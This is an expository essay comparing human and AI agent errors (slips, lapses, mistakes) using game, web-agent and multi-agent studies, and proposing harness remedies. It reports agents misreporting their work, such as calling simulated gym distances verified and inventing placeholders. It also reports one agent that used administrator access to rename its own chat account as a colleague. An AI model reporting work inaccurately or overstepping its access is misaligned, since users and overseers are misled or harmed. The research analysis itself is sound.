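*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of people and agents. It uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of coloured-grid games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the aim by pressing keys or clicking and watching what changes. Each game has several levels, which introduce new rules or combine old ones.

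The design suits the question because it combines routine and unfamiliar work. Anyone who has used a computer is practised at pressing the intended key, but they still have to work out what the key does and what to do with it.

The researchers paid people to play games while saying everything they were thinking. Each participant passed a microphone check and completed a practice game within 10 minutes, then received three games with a limit of an hour each. After about 10 seconds of silence, a message reminded them to keep talking. The researchers kept only completed games, leaving 144 trajectories from 64 people, covering 25 games and 136,876 actions.

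The comparison uses 250 published trajectories of agents on the same games. The error counts cover 119 successful runs with three harnesses built for this kind of task. VISTA stores what the agent has seen so the agent can look it up later, Schema has the agent build a working program of the game, and OPINE-World has the agent test hypotheses and check its program against past moves. The models were versions of Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol.

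Liu and colleagues sorted errors into three types. An execution error is an input that differs from the operation the player intended, which is close to the definition of a slip. One participant clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened, and clicked in a different spot. A planning failure is an attempt that does not achieve an explicit goal or subgoal. One participant planned to position an orange object and then move a yellow one, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The third type is a wrong belief that the player accepted, as opposed to a tentative guess. One participant was convinced that a shape had to enter another shape before it could change length, and later discovered that clicking its white endpoint was enough.

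The researchers identified these errors by comparing what the player said and did with the game's source code and with what happened on screen. They then looked for later evidence that the player had corrected each error. They also counted how often a player expressed ignorance instead of a wrong belief.

| Type of event | People, 144 runs | People, later corrected | Agents, 119 runs | Agents, later corrected |
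|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | 136 | 134 | 7 | 6 |
| Planning failure | 1,002 | 916 | 822 | 728 |
| Accepted wrong belief | 15 | 11 | 593 | 451 |
| Said they did not understand a rule | 79 | – | 29 | – |
| Did not know the aim of the level | 57 | – | 83 | – |

People made 136 execution errors in 136,876 actions, or about 1 in 1,000. That rate is lower than Panko's rates for typing but about ten times the Department of Energy's limit for routine work.

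The agents' execution error rate has to be estimated, because the study does not give the number of actions in the 119 runs. Those runs can't contain more than the 99,930 actions in the full set of 250 agent runs, so the rate was at least 1 in about 14,300. A rough upper limit comes from 295 levels for which the researchers could measure how many more actions agents with specialised harnesses took to finish after recognising all the main rules. The average was 49.2, which makes about 14,500 actions in total, nearly all of them with the same three harnesses. Seven errors in 14,500 actions is about 1 in 2,100, and the true rate is probably lower because the runs included many other actions. At either rate, the agents made fewer execution errors per action than people did.

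People's and agents' plans failed at almost the same rate, with 7.0 failed attempts per completed game for people and 6.9 for agents. Execution errors made up 12% of people's combined execution and planning errors and 0.8% of agents'. Including the wrong beliefs in the total hardly changes the human share but reduces the agents' share to 0.5%.

So both groups nearly always did what they meant to do, and most of their errors came from not yet understanding the game. The agents showed this pattern more strongly than the humans did. But the study does not measure how likely a plan is to fail, because it does not count successful attempts.

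### What could explain the difference

Human participants had to move a pointer to the right place and press at the right moment, while agents sent the game written commands. An agent can still write the wrong command, but it cannot misplace or mistime a press. Many of the 136 human errors may therefore be ones that agents had no opportunity to make. A fairer test of execution would have people type their moves too.

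The large difference in wrong beliefs, 15 for people against 593 for agents, probably reflects how the two groups express themselves more than how often they are wrong. Agents write explicit claims in their reasoning, notes and code, which anyone can check against the game. People often spoke loosely. One participant described an enemy as following the player's path and left out the delay in its movement, while an agent playing the same game listed a patrolling enemy's five row coordinates and its eight-move round trip. Liu and colleagues found such loose descriptions in 50% of the human runs and 14.3% of the agents' successful ones. A loose description is harder to get wrong, and a person may also hold a false belief without stating it.

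Planning failures also include more than mistakes. Some were experiments. One participant trying to connect two shapes said they would "try and see what happens". Overall, 28% of people's actions and 31% of the agents' both pursued a goal and gathered information. An attempt like this that fails but teaches the player a rule still achieves part of what the player intended. Other failed attempts may have begun with a lapse, such as forgetting which object to move first.

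The study has no separate category for lapses. The closest is what Liu and colleagues call drift, in which a player recognises a rule of the game and later abandons it. GPT-6 Astra abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised (25%) when it played through the benchmark's standard interface, which lets the agent carry notes forward. With a harness that preserved more of its reasoning, it abandoned 4 of 132 (3%) and completed all 25 games instead of 12. The drift rates for Schema and OPINE-World were also about 4%. Some drift may be a change of mind, and the records of the two Astra configurations differ in how much reasoning they show. But losing a known rule when the harness keeps less of the record looks very much like a lapse. The execution errors in the table would not include it.

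The comparison also covers only successful attempts. The human data exclude participants who gave up or ran out of time, and the researchers likewise selected VISTA runs that were completed. The agents that struggled most, those using the standard interface, are missing from the error counts. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, finished 30 of the 183 levels and no complete game. Failed runs would presumably add more planning failures and wrong beliefs for both groups, making execution errors an even smaller share.

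Two doubts remain about the measurements. Liu and colleagues checked samples of their other labels by hand and found 97% to 100% correct, but they report no such check for the error labels. The games may also have been more familiar to the agents than to the people. In runs with these three harnesses, agents recognised 7% to 11% of rules before the rules first took effect, compared with 4% for people. The agents may have inferred more from the opening screen or seen descriptions of these public games in training. The researchers say early recognition alone does not establish which.

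### Whether AI errors follow human ideas of difficulty

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that language models err in a different pattern from people. In their account, people err at the edges of their knowledge, so their mistakes cluster around topics they find hard. Human mistakes also become more frequent with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Language models err at seemingly random times, without clustering by topic, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Models are also equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

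If this is true of agents, they are at least as likely to make an error on an easy step as on a hard one, and it makes little sense to call any of their work nearly reliable.

Their description of people fits mistakes much better than slips. James Reason knew how to make tea when he spooned cat food into the teapot. Slips occur in the tasks people know best, and they make up most human errors, according to the shares in *Human Error Types*. It is therefore not unusual for a person to fail at an easy task, but it would be unusual for them to fail at the same one repeatedly while paying attention to it.

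Several results support the claim that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got Jo's car-wash question wrong in every run without further instructions. GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 ARC-AGI-3 games with a suitable harness, but did much worse than people on the spatial puzzles in TuringSpace. Low-level execution also limited web agents even when they had a human plan, though those agents used small models.

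The models' errors cluster around strong associations from training, not around topics that people find hard. Answers to the car-wash question changed with the distance, and models did worse on altered riddles if they had memorised the originals. These results do not support the claim that the errors are random. An outsider who doesn't know the associations will see no pattern, just as someone who has never watched a person drive home by habit might find it bizarre that a driver sets out for fish and returns without any.

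Schneier and Sanders themselves describe several patterns in models' behaviour. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they can in an opinion poll. Models tend to use words that were common in their training data, which Schneier and Sanders compare to the human tendency to say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models also retrieve facts from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Each of these patterns makes errors more predictable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's errors are spread evenly across all subjects.

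Their point about confidence has better support. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, people said about once every two games that they did not understand a rule, and agents said so about once every four. Agents said more often than people that they did not know the aim of a level, but they also named at least one possible aim in 79 of those 83 cases, compared with 36 of 57 for people. Together with the 593 wrong beliefs that agents accepted, this suggests that agents do express ignorance but tend to propose a specific answer anyway. The earlier caution applies here too, because people may not voice their guesses.

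Schneier and Sanders, writing in January 2025, mainly discussed models that answer questions, whereas an agent in a game sees the result of each move and can find out that it was wrong. The agents corrected 76% of their recorded wrong beliefs and people corrected 73%, though the human figure is based on only 15 cases.

### What counts as routine for an agent

Whether agents are reliable in routine work depends on what counts as routine for them. Using the work that people find routine assumes that the same work is easy for agents. If a step instead counts as routine when the agent rarely gets it wrong, agents are reliable in routine work by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

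The Department of Energy's handbook warns that research is not knowledge-based work just because highly knowledgeable people do it, and suggests "lack of knowledge" as a better name for that level. An accomplished scientist works mostly from skills and rules, even at the frontier of a field. The response to a rare event can also be routine. In a standard example from nuclear reliability analysis, a reactor's automatic shutdown fails and the crew has to insert the control rods manually. Analysts treat the crew's response as skill-based because the crew has trained for it thoroughly.

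Whether a task is routine depends on who or what performs it. For an agent, the closest equivalent to practice is how often the task appeared in training, but outsiders can rarely measure that. A workable substitute is to test a step alone, with all the necessary information in the prompt and nothing left to decide, and to call the step routine for that agent if the agent performs it almost perfectly. This definition is not circular, because an agent can pass the test on a single step and still fail at the same step during a long job.

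By this standard, writing a familiar program in Python may be routine for an agent even though it would take a person a day, while steering a sofa around a corner on a screen may not be. Whether a task is routine can also depend on the harness. An agent that has used one set of tools without error may have to learn the argument format of another, so its record with the old tools doesn't guarantee that it will use the new ones correctly.

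In the running-total experiment, each part of the task was routine in this sense for most of the models, yet they soon made errors in the full task when they had to answer without reasoning. The distinction is useful here because those models were reliable at individual routine steps but not at routine work made up of many steps. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, agents almost always sent the command they intended over hundreds of moves.

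One likely reason for the difference is that the model has to carry forward its last result to keep a running total, so a single error affects every later total, while a key press in a game depends mainly on the current decision. The screen also shows the state of play however the agent got there. GPT-6 Astra's drift fits this explanation, since the agent lost rules it had already worked out far more often when its harness preserved less of its reasoning. Agents may therefore come closest to human reliability in routine actions that don't depend on earlier ones, and fall furthest short in routine work that requires remembering what they have already done.

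## Detection, recovery and remedies for each type of error

Distinguishing slips from mistakes is useful in practice if it helps predict which errors an actor will notice and what would prevent the others. The usual argument is that an actor can detect a slip by comparing its action with its intention, but can't detect a mistake this way because the action matches the intention.

*Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reviews the research behind this argument. A typist can notice a slip, such as hitting the wrong key, without looking at the screen, but someone who makes a mistake needs a surprising result, an obstacle or another person to reveal it. The guest with the copper kettle got a surprising result when the kettle stayed cold.

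### How often people detect their own errors

Reason judged that people usually detect skill-based errors quickly and effectively, but find mistakes difficult to detect and often need outside help. His table, as reproduced in the online notes *Human Error*, gives no percentages for detection. The online guide *Human Error Types* gives percentages but does not name the studies behind them.

| Level | Errors people detect themselves | Errors people detect and correct |
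|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 86% | about 70% |
| Rule-based | 73% | about 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 70% | about 25% |

The levels differ more in how often people correct errors than in how often they detect them. On these figures, people correct about four in five of the skill-based errors they detect, but little more than a third of the knowledge-based ones. This makes sense because a typist who notices a wrong letter already knows the right one, whereas the guest who noticed that her kettle was cold still had to find out why, and her first explanation was wrong.

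Allwood's experiment with statistics students supports the basic argument more directly. Alexander reports that the students detected 87% of their execution errors, which resemble slips, and 52% of their method errors, which resemble mistakes. The gap came entirely from sudden recognition, through which the students caught 64% of the execution errors and 23% of the method errors. They caught similar shares of both (22% and 26%) by becoming suspicious of an odd result.

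The database search experiment gave a less clear result. In one condition, people missed similar proportions of their slips and lapses (16%), rule-based mistakes (14%) and knowledge-based mistakes (18%). In the other, they missed 5%, 6% and 32%. Rule-based mistakes were about as easy to detect as slips and lapses in both conditions. A database responds to each query at once, which may have given people frequent chances to notice a wrong result.

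Alexander's own study of pilots' reports seems to contradict the argument, but pilots rarely report a slip that they correct immediately, so the slips in her sample are mostly ones they missed. She found no significant difference in who detected slips, lapses and mistakes, and air traffic controllers caught more than half of each. Pilots themselves caught 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors but only 31 of 164 skill-based ones. A diary study that she describes has the opposite bias, because it leaves out errors that its 75 participants never learned about. They needed another person to point out only 15.6% of the errors they recorded.

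Panko reports the widest gap in detection rates between types of error. In rough figures from studies of spreadsheet building and testing, people detect 85% to 99% of slips and lapses, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no errors in the design of the whole model, such as leaving out a category of costs. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation adds that mistakes can remain a matter of debate after someone detects them, because the ideal plan is not always obvious in hindsight.

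### How often agents recover without help

An agent's stated decision and its tool call usually both stay in the prompt, so the model can compare them at the next step. If the argument about humans also applies to agents, they should recover from slips more often than from mistakes. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents later corrected 89% of their failed plans and 76% of their wrong beliefs, but they made only seven execution errors, too few for a comparison.

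*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery on a larger scale. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 trajectories of agents that browse the web, edit documents and work across several desktop applications. Two language models independently marked the errors, and three researchers then checked every label. An error counted as recovered once the recorded state showed that the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it without outside help.

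In one example, an agent had to enter a departure city on an airline's website. It selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to start again. This was a slip if the agent meant to select the departure field, and a mistake if it took the address bar for that field.

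Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate varied considerably between models and tasks. The last column of the next table gives the number of unrecovered errors per run.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
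| Kimi K2.5, desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors unrecovered per run because it made fewer errors. GPT-5's low rate does not show that it is worse at recovering, because it worked on different tasks in a different harness, and its records lack screenshots, which left the annotators with less evidence of recovery.

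Successful recoveries took a median of two steps in the desktop and browser tasks and three in the web tasks. Agents typically recognised the error after about one step, but the time they then took to fix it varied much more, and the slowest recovery took 78 steps in total. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For example, an agent may keep switching between two product pages and then choose the right product. These figures cover only errors that agents recovered from, so they don't show that agents notice most errors within a step.

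Only complete recovery was associated with a higher success rate. Among the 727 runs that contained an error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those where they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those where they recovered from none. Partial recovery may still help, because the runs with partial recovery may have involved harder tasks. Those runs must contain at least two errors, while a run with no recovery may contain only one.

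Duan and colleagues do not report recovery rates by error type, but one of their results suggests that type matters. When an agent had already recovered from one error in a run, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first recovery. Another explanation is that some types are easier to recover from. The first recovery would then indicate an easy type, and a second error of that type would also be easy, even if the agent had learned nothing.

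Their data could also test whether the distinction between slips and mistakes is useful for detection. They trained a program to predict, from the task's goal and up to five recent steps, whether an agent would recover from an error. Depending on the model, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would not recover from. If the distinction is useful, telling the program which kind of error had occurred should improve its predictions.

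### Replanning from the same false belief

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied recovery by working back from 95 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, an instance of Claude read the whole trajectory and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. Half of these errors occurred in roughly the first fifth of the run.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those runs, this evidence was already there when the error began. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41, they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

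An agent, tool or checking program flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

Suppose a team of AI agents needs a gym's opening hours and has saved a page for the wrong branch. The page doesn't list the hours, so the team keeps reloading it. The agent in charge notices the repetition and makes a new plan to search the page for the word "hours". When that fails, it plans to download the page as text. It has detected the loop but not the mistake, so the belief that this is the right page remains in the team's notes.

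This resembles the human figures, in which people detect most knowledge-based mistakes but correct few of them. It also fits the kinds of error in the sample. Wang and colleagues attributed 42% of the original errors to wrong decisions despite adequate information, and 11% to observations an agent misread or dropped. Most of these are probably mistakes in Reason's sense, though some of the dropped observations could be lapses. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted something it had not observed or gave a tool a placeholder, such as a file path named `path_to_local_copy`. Fabrications don't fit obviously into any category of human error, but a placeholder could be a lapse if the agent had meant to replace it.

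The study reports no check of Claude's labels by human annotators. In 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the step they considered decisive, and the step where Claude said the error began was within one step of it in 59% of cases. The two need not match, because an error can start well before the step that makes the failure certain.

The 52% error recovery rate in ReInBench and the 10% rate at which agents acted on contrary evidence in Wang and colleagues' study are not comparable. ReInBench includes successful runs and counts every error, while Wang and colleagues selected failed runs and focused on the error that led to each failure. Their sample therefore excludes any run in which an agent used the evidence and saved the task. The studies also cover different systems, with single agents in ReInBench and teams in the other. The failed runs can show how recovery goes wrong, but they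 can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Remedies for slips and lapses

If the type of error predicts the remedy, changes that help with slips should do little for mistakes, and vice versa. Several experiments on models and agents tested changes that could serve as remedies. The next table matches these changes to types of error, but the matches are interpretations because the experiments were not designed to compare types of error.

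| Nearest type | What changed | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Web agents chose from a numbered list of valid actions | Invalid actions fell from 34% to 2% | Models that were unsure picked arbitrarily |
| Lapse | The harness preserved more of the agent's reasoning | Abandoned rules fell from 25% to 3% | The records showed different amounts of reasoning |
| Rule-based mistake | A hint told the model to follow the problem as written or that it contained no errors | Accuracy on altered problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45% | The model had already noticed most of the changes |
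| Rule-based mistake | The model set out the situation and task before answering | Correct answers rose from 0% to 85% | One question and one model |
| Knowledge-based mistake | The same model criticised each proposed action | No improvement | The critic had no new information |

Reason used the term "forcing function" for something that blocks a person until they correct an error, such as a lock that will not accept the wrong key. The first result shows that a numbered list similarly rules out most invalid actions, but it doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong valid one. A better measure of the benefit is therefore how many tasks the same model completes when only the format changes.

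If an agent specifies an edit by line number, the harness will accept any line that exists, including the wrong one. If the agent has to quote the text it wants to replace, the harness can reject the edit when that text is missing or appears more than once. This should catch many slips and give the agent a chance to correct them, but it won't catch a mistake in which the agent quotes the right text and replaces it with a wrong solution.

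Confirmation works for slips only if it displays what the agent got wrong. An agent that meant to edit `app/settings.py` can recognise its slip when the harness displays `tests/settings.py`. Displaying the action is enough for a slip, but when the agent is mistaken about what the action does, the harness must display the effect. The agent whose misquoted command began deleting a whole drive believed that the command named one desktop folder, so displaying the command again would probably have produced another approval. The harness would have had to work out how Windows would read the command and display the real target, the C: drive.

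The usefulness of an undo function depends less on the type of error. Alexander cites word processors that keep a temporary copy of a file in case the user deletes it by accident. A harness could similarly move deleted files to a recycle bin, which would have made several of the reported deletions harmless if somebody had noticed the loss in time.

Lapses need a different kind of check, because nothing happens at the moment someone forgets a step. Among the errors pilots caught in the cockpit, routine checks revealed 17 of 36 lapses but only 5 of 17 slips. The numbers are small, but they support checking at fixed points instead of waiting for something to look wrong. An agent's harness could keep the user's restrictions outside the conversation history and add them back after every compaction. It could also compare the finished work with the original request before the agent reports success.

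### Warnings before an action runs

A harness can also try to catch errors of every type before they take effect. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a warning system from records of past runs. They labelled the actions in those runs, joined them into a network that shows which actions followed which and what the agent observed in between, and trained a classifier on it. When an agent proposes an action, the classifier checks whether it fits a pattern that has led to problems. If it does, the agent receives a warning that names the type of problem but not the correct action, and then chooses again.

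Zheng and colleagues tested the warnings with three language models on four benchmarks, including household chores and travel planning. They raised the agents' pass ratio by 14.69% on average. The classifier named the correct category 62% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Language models that classified the same actions without examples did so less than half the time, though they could have noticed an error and still put it in the wrong category.

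The categories include repeating an action, trying one before its preconditions hold, and failing to act once they hold. In human terms, the first and third could be lapses and the second a knowledge-based mistake. The average gain combines the categories, so it does not show which type of error the warnings prevented. Records of past runs also help more with familiar errors than with new problems, where knowledge-based mistakes are most likely.

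### Cues and tests for mistakes

The table gives little support for the obvious remedy for a rule-based mistake, which is just to point out that the case is unusual. The model that received the hints had usually detected the change already, so it needed a reason to take the existing countersign seriously more than it needed another one.

Making the model state its goal worked much better on the car-wash question. This one small experiment suggests a general approach of making the agent compare its solution with the goal before it acts.

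For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues consider a similar remedy, a task contract that fixes the requirements and limits at the start so that later checks do not depend on the agent's own summary of them. They judged that such contracts could have addressed 67% of the failures they studied. A contract might also help when an agent copies a skill file's example and leaves out a setting that the user explicitly requested, because the contract would list that setting. These judgements come from reading trajectories, and nobody reran the failed tasks with contracts in place.

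A knowledge-based mistake calls for a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong. The agent in the openpyxl case ran tests, but only against the newer version it had installed. Importing the module from the project's folder would have exposed the mistake in one step. Before running a test, an agent could write down the result it expects if its diagnosis is false. If it would expect the same result if the diagnosis were true, the test can't check the diagnosis.

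People often need an outsider at this point. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by the safety researcher David Woods, in which operators easily detected their own execution errors but needed someone with a fresh view to identify a wrong diagnosis. They also cite evidence that outsiders, particularly experts, detect mistakes more easily than slips. This is plausible because an outsider can see that a plan is bad without knowing what the person meant to do at each moment.

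The critic in the planning experiment had little independence because it was the same model reading the same history. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge that reads the evidence the original agents ignored could have observed and affected 74% of the failures they studied. They put the figure for checking beliefs against the environment at 43%. Either remedy could still fail, because an agent can dismiss a correct warning. In 19 of the failed runs, an agent had acknowledged the contrary evidence and continued anyway.

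### When the wrong label leads to the wrong fix

Retrying makes sense after a slip, because the plan is sound and the agent will probably carry it out correctly the second time. It is a poor response to a mistake, because it repeats a faulty plan. For example, if a settings file contains the wrong database port, an agent can restart the database ten times and see the same "connection refused" message each time.

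Returning an agent to an earlier state has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the original error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

They also describe a run, from outside their sample, that shows how far a wrong label could mislead. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

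The useful fix for this run is to make the agent check whom it has contacted, because its false belief that it had asked Alex made waiting seem reasonable. An investigator who looked only at the end of the run might call it a communication failure and have the agent resend unanswered messages, but the second message would go to the same wrong person. A time limit would end the wait sooner without getting the agent the code. Restoring the agent's memory would not change the renamed account back, because the account belongs to the company's chat system.

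Even an accurate label can fail to identify the remedy. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST's label for incorrect verification to 44 runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in another 16, a corrupted handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. Telling the checking agent to be more careful would be too vague for any of these. To catch a fabrication, the agent has to check where a claim came from, and to catch a corrupted handoff, it has to compare the task with the user's original request.

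Sometimes the fix belongs in the harness. In 25 runs from one of the study's collections, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of those runs, most often the web-browsing agent. Better browsing might have corrected a real error earlier in the run, but it would not have stopped the harness from producing an answer after a crash.

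Treating a slip as a mistake can also do damage. Suppose an agent correctly decides to change `app/settings.py` but slips and edits the file in `tests` instead, and the program still fails. If the harness then prompts it to reconsider its diagnosis, it may abandon a correct explanation and start changing files that were fine. Showing it the path of the file it edited would take less work and preserve the correct plan.
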